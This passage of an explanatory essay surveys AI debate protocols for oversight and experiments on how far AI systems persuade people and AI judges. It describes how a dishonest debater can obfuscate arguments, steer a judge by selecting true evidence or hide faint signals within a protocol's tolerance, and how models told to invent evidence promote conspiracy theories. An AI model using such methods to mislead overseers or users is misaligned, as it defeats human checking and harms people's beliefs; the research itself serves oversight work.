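4. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Do the same for that claim, and keep going.

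The person who builds the argument doesn't know which claims are false either, so an equally capable opponent may not be able to help, even though competition between equals was supposed to protect the judge. Barnes and Christiano give several worked examples but don't measure how often such arguments defeat an expert, so it is hard to say how common the problem would be outside physics.

The honest side can't solve this problem just by giving a simpler argument. An experienced physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because she has seen many similar problems, but a judge who hasn't seen them needs every shortcut explained. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about individual steps, which they think is probably unreasonable to expect.

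Letting debaters say that the question is too hard doesn't help much either. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who shows that nobody can settle a question within the debate. But if the judge readily accepts that claim, a dishonest debater can use it against any long and correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments short enough for someone to find the flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. This is far less than the PSPACE theorem covers, because the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If they have only a reasonable amount of time, debate can settle roughly those claims whose full argument a debater could write out for a judge to check.

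### Writing out every step

For claims of this smaller kind, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way to give the honest side a winning strategy that it has enough computing power to carry out. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. Because Alice can no longer hide the difficult parts, Bob's work grows only slightly faster than the length of her argument, even if she has unlimited computing power.

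The method relies on what Barnes and Christiano call *cross-examination*. They found that dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided what these meant only when they knew where the debate was heading. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to what happened later, which is easy to arrange with software but hard with human witnesses.

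People's judgements also vary. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree the flaw exists. If Bob objects, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

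The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. It depends on *K*, a limit on how much small differences in individual judgements can change the final conclusion. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K* points. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has to measure the raters' agreement to within 1/600 and requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these figures to make a proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60 percent chance of winning. To improve on that, the organisers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

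A more basic limitation is that the whole argument may be too long for anyone to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen even when the system's own reasoning is short, because the version a human could check may be far longer. If the length of the human version grows with the square of the system's, 10,000 steps become 100 million. The debaters then have to break the claim into smaller ones and explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

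### Making the persuader find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change which side has to find an error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones, as before. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give each one a probability, rather than say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

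In the factoring example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50 percent. One is true and the other false, so he is quite wrong about both. But to take advantage of this, Alice has to say which claim he has underrated, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. Bob wins if neither side can find the flaw.

The main result on false claims is that Bob can, with effort comparable to Alice's, win on average against a dishonest Alice no matter how she obfuscates her argument. He does this by choosing probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth.

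This protection has a drawback for an honest Alice, because Bob can also be unfairly sceptical of a sound argument. Suppose her conclusion requires 1,000 independent steps, all of which are correct. If Bob gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, each estimate is almost exactly right, and Alice can hardly show that it is too low. But together his estimates imply only about a 37 percent chance that all the steps are correct.

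To be sure of winning, Alice needs a *stable* argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't change the probability of the main claim much. If her conclusion needed only 900 of the 1,000 steps to be correct, Bob's slight scepticism wouldn't matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who defends her code with many tests. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but still accept that together they make it likely that the code works.

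Some true claims may have no stable argument that Alice can find, and the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the safe side, since the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. It is also reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. But a long mathematical proof might also fail the stability requirement, because one bad step can ruin the result.

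The guarantee against false claims is weaker than strict soundness because it holds only on average. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs a Bob who can beat it, so it doesn't show that a Bob trained against one Alice would protect the judge from a new one with different tactics. The theory is also still changing. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using each claim's probability given other claims instead of its probability on its own. Three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

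### How little the judge has to read

Even when both debaters can do their part, the judge's time may be the scarcest resource. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a question's *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose a computer can answer the question with a circuit of about a million simple components, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every component. If her final answer is wrong, at least one output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names that component. It takes 20 bits to pick out one component in a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the component's output and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in all. For a circuit of size *s*, the total is at most:

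log₂(*s*) + 3

A circuit a thousand times larger would add only about ten bits. The paper also proves that, for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits at most proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. She can't do much better, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, she has to inspect at least about log₂(*n*) of them. Choosing at random what to inspect doesn't help in the main case.

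This result removes one worry about debate, that a judge would need to read more and more as the questions became harder. It doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad component. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a judge can understand three bits of a circuit on their own but may need the rest of the page to understand three words of a contract.

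### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

All these protocols aim to get the right answer to the judge's question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider what else the judge may learn during a debate. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is, but she selects her evidence so that it also suggests that someone neglected the maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

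A variation on another of their examples shows how much freedom Alice has. Suppose two firms each maintain half of the bridge, and any bad weld proves that the bridge has a fault. There are four bad welds, three in one firm's half and one in the other's, and the judge thinks each firm is equally likely to have the three. If Alice searched at random and reported the first bad weld she found, it would be in the worse half three times out of four, so the judge would be right to become 75 percent confident that the firm responsible for it was the worse one. But if Alice wants to blame the northern firm, she can always report a northern weld, even if the other three are in the south. In that case, the judge becomes 75 percent confident that the northern firm is worse, which is false, although Alice has won honestly. Bob can't object that the weld is sound, and he gains nothing by defending the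 northern firm.

The paper's theorems cover a narrower case, the version of debate with human raters, in which Alice predicts how likely each judgement is. Because the protocol tolerates small errors, she can shift all her predictions slightly up or down to signal something about a separate question. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect her chance of winning. The information they carry grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, up to roughly all there is to know about that question.

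But the signal is extremely faint. The protocol's tolerance shrinks as *K* grows, and even with *K* = 1, the most tolerant case the theorems cover, the shifts guaranteed to be safe for Alice are smaller than 1/2,400. They would take millions of rounds to add up to much. The result also measures how much the debate discloses, not whether the judge ends up with a false belief. Choosing among true arguments, as with the welds, is probably a more practical way to mislead someone, but the theorems don't measure how well it would work on people.

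Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's predictions over many rounds. This would reveal small shifts in the same direction, even if each is within the tolerance. In their model, an Alice who makes no such shifts still wins at least 60 percent of the time when her claim is true, while one whose shifts are large enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1 percent of the time. The check requires more work from the judge and covers only persistent shifts in predictions, so it wouldn't stop Alice from choosing the northern weld. The judge could hold another debate about which firm did worse, but she would first have to notice that she had formed an opinion about it.

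## How far do AI systems now move people's beliefs, and does truth help?

Debate protocols give a judge time, rules and an opponent who wants to expose errors, but most people who talk with a persuasive AI system have none of these. Researchers have run large experiments to measure how much these conversations change people's beliefs. Usually, one person exchanges typed messages with one persuader for a few minutes.

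### AI systems against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. A website then paired them with an AI system or a human for a text conversation, without telling them which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

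The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best four in each group won between £250 and £1,000, except among the randomly chosen online workers. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, picking those they expected to argue best.

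The AI systems moved people by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and every group of humans did worse:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
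| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the gap was 6.0 points, and after coaching it was 4.1. The coaching let the debaters chat with the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made 54 percent more checkable claims afterwards, but their one-point gain in persuasion could be due to chance. Even the best debater achieved an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI in those experiments.

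Earlier comparisons were less favourable to AI. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two reviews that found AI systems and humans about equally persuasive overall, one covering 121 randomised trials and the other eight studies. The larger review dates from December 2023 and predates every system that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

### What a shift of 13 points amounts to

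An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moves by 13, or that one person in seven moves by about 90 and the rest don't move. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48 percent of participants who began opposed to a proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups. These conversions don't necessarily involve large changes of mind, since a move from 43 to 56 counts as changing sides and an equal move from 10 to 23 doesn't. A few people would probably have crossed the middle without any persuasion, because people's ratings vary a little each time they're asked.

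For present systems, this is far from persuading anyone of any claim. It also falls short of persuading most people of most claims, because just over half of the opponents weren't persuaded, even on issues that skilled debaters had picked as easy to argue for. Most of the ten proposals were matters of opinion, so a shift in agreement isn't a false acceptance, and none resembled the claim that 1+1 = 3.

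The results are much closer to the weaker meanings of "nearly anything". With a 48 percent success rate, a persuader that needs only one convert would probably find one among a handful of opponents. But that rate is for a policy on which reasonable people differ, and we can infer little from it about how likely the persuader is to find someone who will help it do something dangerous.

The fourth experiment measured a single action, donating to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21 pence more on average after talking with an AI and about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI's lead was larger for this action than for political attitudes, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy to agree to, much easier than Caplan's example of an act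 that people resist more than any other.

Most of the effect on attitudes had gone when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An effect that lasts a few minutes is enough for a persuader who needs a donation, a signature or a password, but one who needs a lasting belief would therefore have to keep coming back, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

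Knowledge of the issue gave people some protection against the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Gorgias conceded that the orator wouldn't beat the doctor before people who know medicine, and this result supports at most a weak version of that claim. Because the figures compare the AI with humans, the smaller lead may partly reflect humans doing better with informed listeners rather than the AI doing worse.

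### More claims than anyone can check

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Those systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

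This counts against the idea that the AI won through deep insight into its listeners. The restriction mainly limited its ability to supply information. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of how well the AI understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

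It is unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and since it restricted length and speed together, it can't show which mattered more.

But the number of claims alone makes checking difficult. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 would take over an hour, and the conversation lasts 14 minutes. Checking 12 would take 24 minutes. An observer can limit how much a persuader writes without knowing anything about the subject, just as the town official can pick welds at random. The limit removes only the AI's lead, though, since the restricted systems still moved people about as far as coached debating champions did.

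Hackenburg had led a larger study of the same mechanism, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), it covered nearly 77,000 British participants and 91,000 conversations. A model's size made only a modest difference to its persuasiveness. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and the right instructions by up to 27 percent. After such training, small, widely available models could match the most advanced ones, which suggests that persuasiveness doesn't simply rise with general capability, at least among the systems tested.

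The model was most persuasive when instructed to supply as many facts and as much evidence as it could. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that this worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or first asking about the person's views. Three ways of tailoring messages to the individual each added less than one percentage point. This is a little surprising, because the earlier calculation about finding the right message implied that a persuader gains most from a better model of its listener. Demographic details and a stated opinion may be too crude to provide one. An AI in conversation also learns something about the listener from their replies, even if it has no personal details beforehand.

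Instructions to supply information also reduced accuracy. Under them, only 62 percent of the claims made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. If the model went from 10 claims to 20 at those rates, its listener would hear about 12 true claims instead of 8, and about 8 false ones instead of 2. She would learn more from the 20 claims than from the 10, provided she could tell the true ones from the false.

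Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

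### Voters

Another 2025 study, in *Nature*, tested AI systems that argued for leading candidates during real election campaigns. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that the systems moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters shifted by as much as 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one respondent in ten in those two countries changed how they intended to vote, and about one in 25 in the United States.

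One in 25 was enough to decide the imaginary election described earlier, but rival campaigns in a real one would have access to similar systems. Rand also pointed out that intentions aren't votes. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. For the British study in *Science*, Rand said around half remained, while The Decoder reports 36 to 42 percent.

As in that study, much of the persuasive effect seems to have come from the evidence in the messages, since systems were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. Most of the claims researchers checked were accurate, but the systems arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Rand thinks this is probably because the models reflect similar inaccuracies on the internet.

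### The same system arguing for and against a conspiracy

If people respond to evidence, the truth might have an advantage, because it usually has better evidence. Mercier's account of vigilant listeners gives some reason to expect this. Political attitudes are a poor test, though, since it is often unclear which side is right.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories as false.

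In the first experiment, 1,092 participants talked with a version of GPT-4o that had almost all its safeguards removed and had been told it could invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts is well within what chance could produce, so on average the truth had no detectable advantage. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as somewhat stronger and more informative than those against it. Their trust in AI also rose more after the conversations that misled them.

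A rational observer's posteriors must average out to her prior. Suppose an observer starts at 55 and thinks she is equally likely to hear either side. She would end at about 69 or about 43, which averages to 56, so she roughly follows this rule. Her mistake is instead to treat the side the AI argues as a sign of where the truth lies, or its evidence as a fair sample, when the researchers had chosen the side at random and allowed the AI to make things up.

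Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of participants when the AI argued against the conspiracy, but in only 7 percent when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that large changes of belief may favour the truth, and they found the same pattern with newer models. Part of the difference may come from the scale, however, because participants started at about 55 on average, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 70, for example, can fall by 40 points but can rise by only 30.

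### Requiring the AI to use accurate claims

Costello and colleagues ran two further experiments using GPT-4o with its normal safeguards. They allowed the model to invent evidence in one and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the next. A fourth experiment tested newer models from four companies, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table leaves out one of these models, GPT-5.2, because it mostly refused to promote the theories.

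| System | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

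The normal safeguards hardly changed GPT-4o's ability to persuade, but requiring it to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, while hardly affecting its power to argue against them. Truth gained an advantage because the persuader was restricted, not because listeners had become better at spotting lies.

Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI failed to promote the theory as instructed. This happened about 15 percent of the time, often because the AI began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points. In the rest, the AI raised belief by roughly 8 points, or 64 percent of the standard model's effect.

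An AI that relies almost entirely on true statements can therefore still lead people towards a false conclusion. For example, it might point out that many photographs taken on the Moon show no stars. That is true, but it sounds suspicious to anyone who doesn't know that a camera set for a brightly lit surface can't pick up faint stars. They are like the observer who saw ten genuine heads and didn't know that someone had picked them. Costello and colleagues also found that mostly accurate claims could mislead when they looked only at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Even in the two experiments that let the AI make things up, those conversations raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average.

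The newer models moved people further than GPT-4o did. But they also wrote about twice as much as the standard GPT-4o, had longer conversations, and were tested on a separate sample of participants, so greater skill may not explain the whole difference. Lying more did not obviously help. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most.

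GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the conspiracy it was told to promote in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent, so belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points on average. Its developer, OpenAI, evidently can make a capable model that resists such instructions. This resistance protects people from users who want to misuse the model, but not from a developer who wants to mislead the public or a system that has acquired aims of its own.

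People also differ a lot in how easily an AI moves them. Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated how much a person's final belief would differ between hearing the case for the theory and hearing the case against it. The difference ranged from 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants to 39.1 points in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent AI users were harder to move. A persuader that can choose its audience could use these patterns to do considerably better than the averages.

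### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the AI might have used false or invented information, and talked with a second AI that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99 percent after talking with GPT-4o, and fell to 10 percent after the correction.

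In the fourth experiment, the correction didn't just reverse whatever the first conversation had done. People who had heard the case against the conspiracy also went through the correction, and their belief in the conspiracy stayed lower.

The correction was made under close to the best possible conditions. It came within minutes, from someone who had the full transcript of the deception and knew the persuader's instructions. Participants learned both how the messages had come about and what evidence the other side had, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A real deceiver wouldn't provide either, so, as in the models of competing advocates, the correction works only if somebody who knows the truth wants the observer to know it too.

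People were also more careful about what they would repeat than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post something in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by less than 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues think people may worry that sharing doubtful claims will harm their reputations. If so, it is harder to persuade someone to act publicly on a false belief than to persuade them to hold it.

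Arguments against a conspiracy theory can also work when there is little evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, an AI lowered participants' belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. The evidence that the conversations affected later beliefs was mixed. Neither experiment had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, so it isn't clear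 whether the same techniques could raise belief as easily.

### When the listener has money at stake

People might resist persuasion better if being wrong cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave participants a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

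People working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. They got 82.4 percent right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0 percent and lowering it to 62.4 percent. Financial incentives therefore didn't make people immune to persuasion, although they still got most questions right when Claude tried to mislead them.

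Measured in odds, Claude's effect was almost the same size whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of answering correctly. Claude roughly doubled those odds when it argued for the right answer and roughly halved them when it argued for the wrong one. It lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and raised it by only 12 because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and a partly different set of questions, misleading arguments had the larger effect even in odds. They cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.2, while arguments for the right answer raised them by a factor of 1.7.

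When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed its advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question in the quiz. There was no clear decline when it argued for right answers. People also followed Claude less after it had argued against a right answer and they had stayed at least 80 percent confident in that answer. They appear to have learned that its advice was unreliable from the few questions they could judge for themselves.

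This kind of checking needs no expertise on the other questions, but it worked because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. People would have almost no chance to check a persuader this way if it gave good advice for months and lied once, like the AI that turned the politician against his adviser. The rules also forbade participants to search the web or ask another AI, so the experiment shows how well people resist persuasion with only what they already know. With those tools, most of them could have found many of the trivia answers in seconds.

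### Outside the experiments

Nearly all these participants agreed to discuss a subject for money, whereas real audiences can ignore the message. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that this will limit AI's influence far more than any lack of persuasive skill. He says getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He compares the ten-point average shift in the *Science* study to that of someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

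He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, campaigns spend between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter with AI and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the price of generating text would suggest, because campaigns still have to pay to find and reach voters.

Simon's objection is strongest for a campaign that has to win strangers' attention. It is weaker for companies that run popular chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk with these systems every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their developers could gain influence by choosing which positions the models argue for. A misaligned system inside one of these products could reach the same users without competing for their attention.

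The choice of topics also limits the conclusions. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who firmly believed or rejected their chosen theory, so their main results describe people near the middle of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues included firm opponents, but on questions of policy. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about loosely held views than about whether an AI could talk someone out of a conviction or into betraying a friend.

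Another weakness is that the studies rely on self-reported beliefs, and participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Two results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the reported changes. Some of the attitude change was still there months later, and people who reported believing a conspiracy more didn't become much more willing to post about it, although they should have felt similar pressure to please the researchers on both questions.

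It is also unclear whether longer or closer contact would increase the effects. The conversations with GPT-4o about conspiracies typically lasted five to six minutes, and those about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. All were in text and between strangers. None of these experiments gave the persuader months to build trust or the observer months to check the claims.

There is much less evidence from real workplaces. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an AI agent had pressed a software maintainer over some code, which the maintainer rejected. Maintainers can usually read and test code before they accept it, so they can check far more than someone in a ten-minute chat. But the rejection alone doesn't show that checking protected this maintainer.

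## How often do weaker judges accept a stronger system's wrong answers?

Researchers who study AI oversight test judges on questions with known answers, so that they can count the judges' mistakes. They hide the correct answer from the judge, let a system (usually a more capable one) argue for an answer, and record how often the judge accepts a wrong one. In *consultancy*, a single adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to convince the judge. Researchers compare this with debate between two sides.

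### Why the early results disagreed

Many early experiments used hard questions about long passages of text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes their mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer the questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see the passage and the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in the same setup. Human judges in that work reached up to 88 percent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) let judges see all the information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer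 alone.

Hiding the text from the judge probably explains part of the difference. Suppose the question is why a character sold her house, and the story mentions on page 30 that she needed money for an operation. A judge who can't open the story gains a lot from a debater who quotes that line. If she has the story, she can find the line herself, and the debaters help only if they reason better than she does. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hidden information is therefore a poor stand-in for superior ability. The early successes show that opponents bring out evidence the judge lacks, but they are a much weaker test of whether she can follow an argument beyond her ability.

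The comparison between debate and consultancy also depends on who picks the adviser's answer. In many consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the adviser a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would be right half the time. When the adviser picks its own answer, its accuracy depends on its ability, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat.

### An ordinary explanation is enough

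Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, let the judge see everything. They gave 14 AI models an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main test, 96 were wrong. The researchers then attached different explanations to the same answers:

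| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| A plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. A plain justification raised the acceptance rate by about 13 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion did no better. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, ranging from threats to packing in as much information as possible, and those two had nearly the same effect. Packing in information had worked best on people in the British study in *Science*, but it had no advantage with these judges.

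The judges also accepted more right answers, so they had become more willing to accept answers in general, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change. This can be hard to see from accuracy alone. In the main test, where about half the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by less than two points. If 90 percent of the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from 73 to 82 percent, even though the judges accepted a larger share of the wrong answers.

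The judges responded to what the explanations said. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation that belonged to a different question, every judge became more likely to reject the answer. Generic text with no details also made the judges slightly more likely to reject it. They accepted more wrong answers when the explanation supported the particular answer, whether or not it matched the picture. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named. Judges accepted 27 percent of wrong answers with no explanation, 42.5 percent with a plain explanation, and about 50 percent with an explanation and the box. The box gave no reason to think the object was the right one, but it may have looked like evidence.

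GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers and explanations, and several of the judges were more capable, so this didn't really test a strong persuader against weak judges. Even the larger GPT-5.4 rejected only 27 percent of the wrong answers when they came with a plain justification, down from 35 percent without one. That drop is eight answers, so the average over all 14 judges is more reliable than any one model's result. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although explanations made Luna easier to mislead on another set of images.

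### What a wrong adviser does to people

Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test on people, using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true, spent about 11 minutes in a consultancy or a debate with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The judges could ask questions, and the AI systems had sources to cite. In consultancy, the researchers chose at random whether the adviser argued for the right or the wrong answer.

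Across 448 consultancy sessions, accuracy hardly moved, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. But this average combines two large effects in opposite directions:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

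The share of judges who were right fell from 61 to 37 percent when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and rose from 62 to 84 percent when it argued for the right one. Judges therefore accepted a false answer in nearly two thirds of the sessions where the adviser was wrong. Consultancy looked harmless overall only because the adviser was right in half of all sessions. The adviser did not cause every change, since some judges moved away from the answer it supported.

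Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Judges who began with the right answer were also less likely to abandon it in debate than in consultancy. Those with mainstream views abandoned it in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions.

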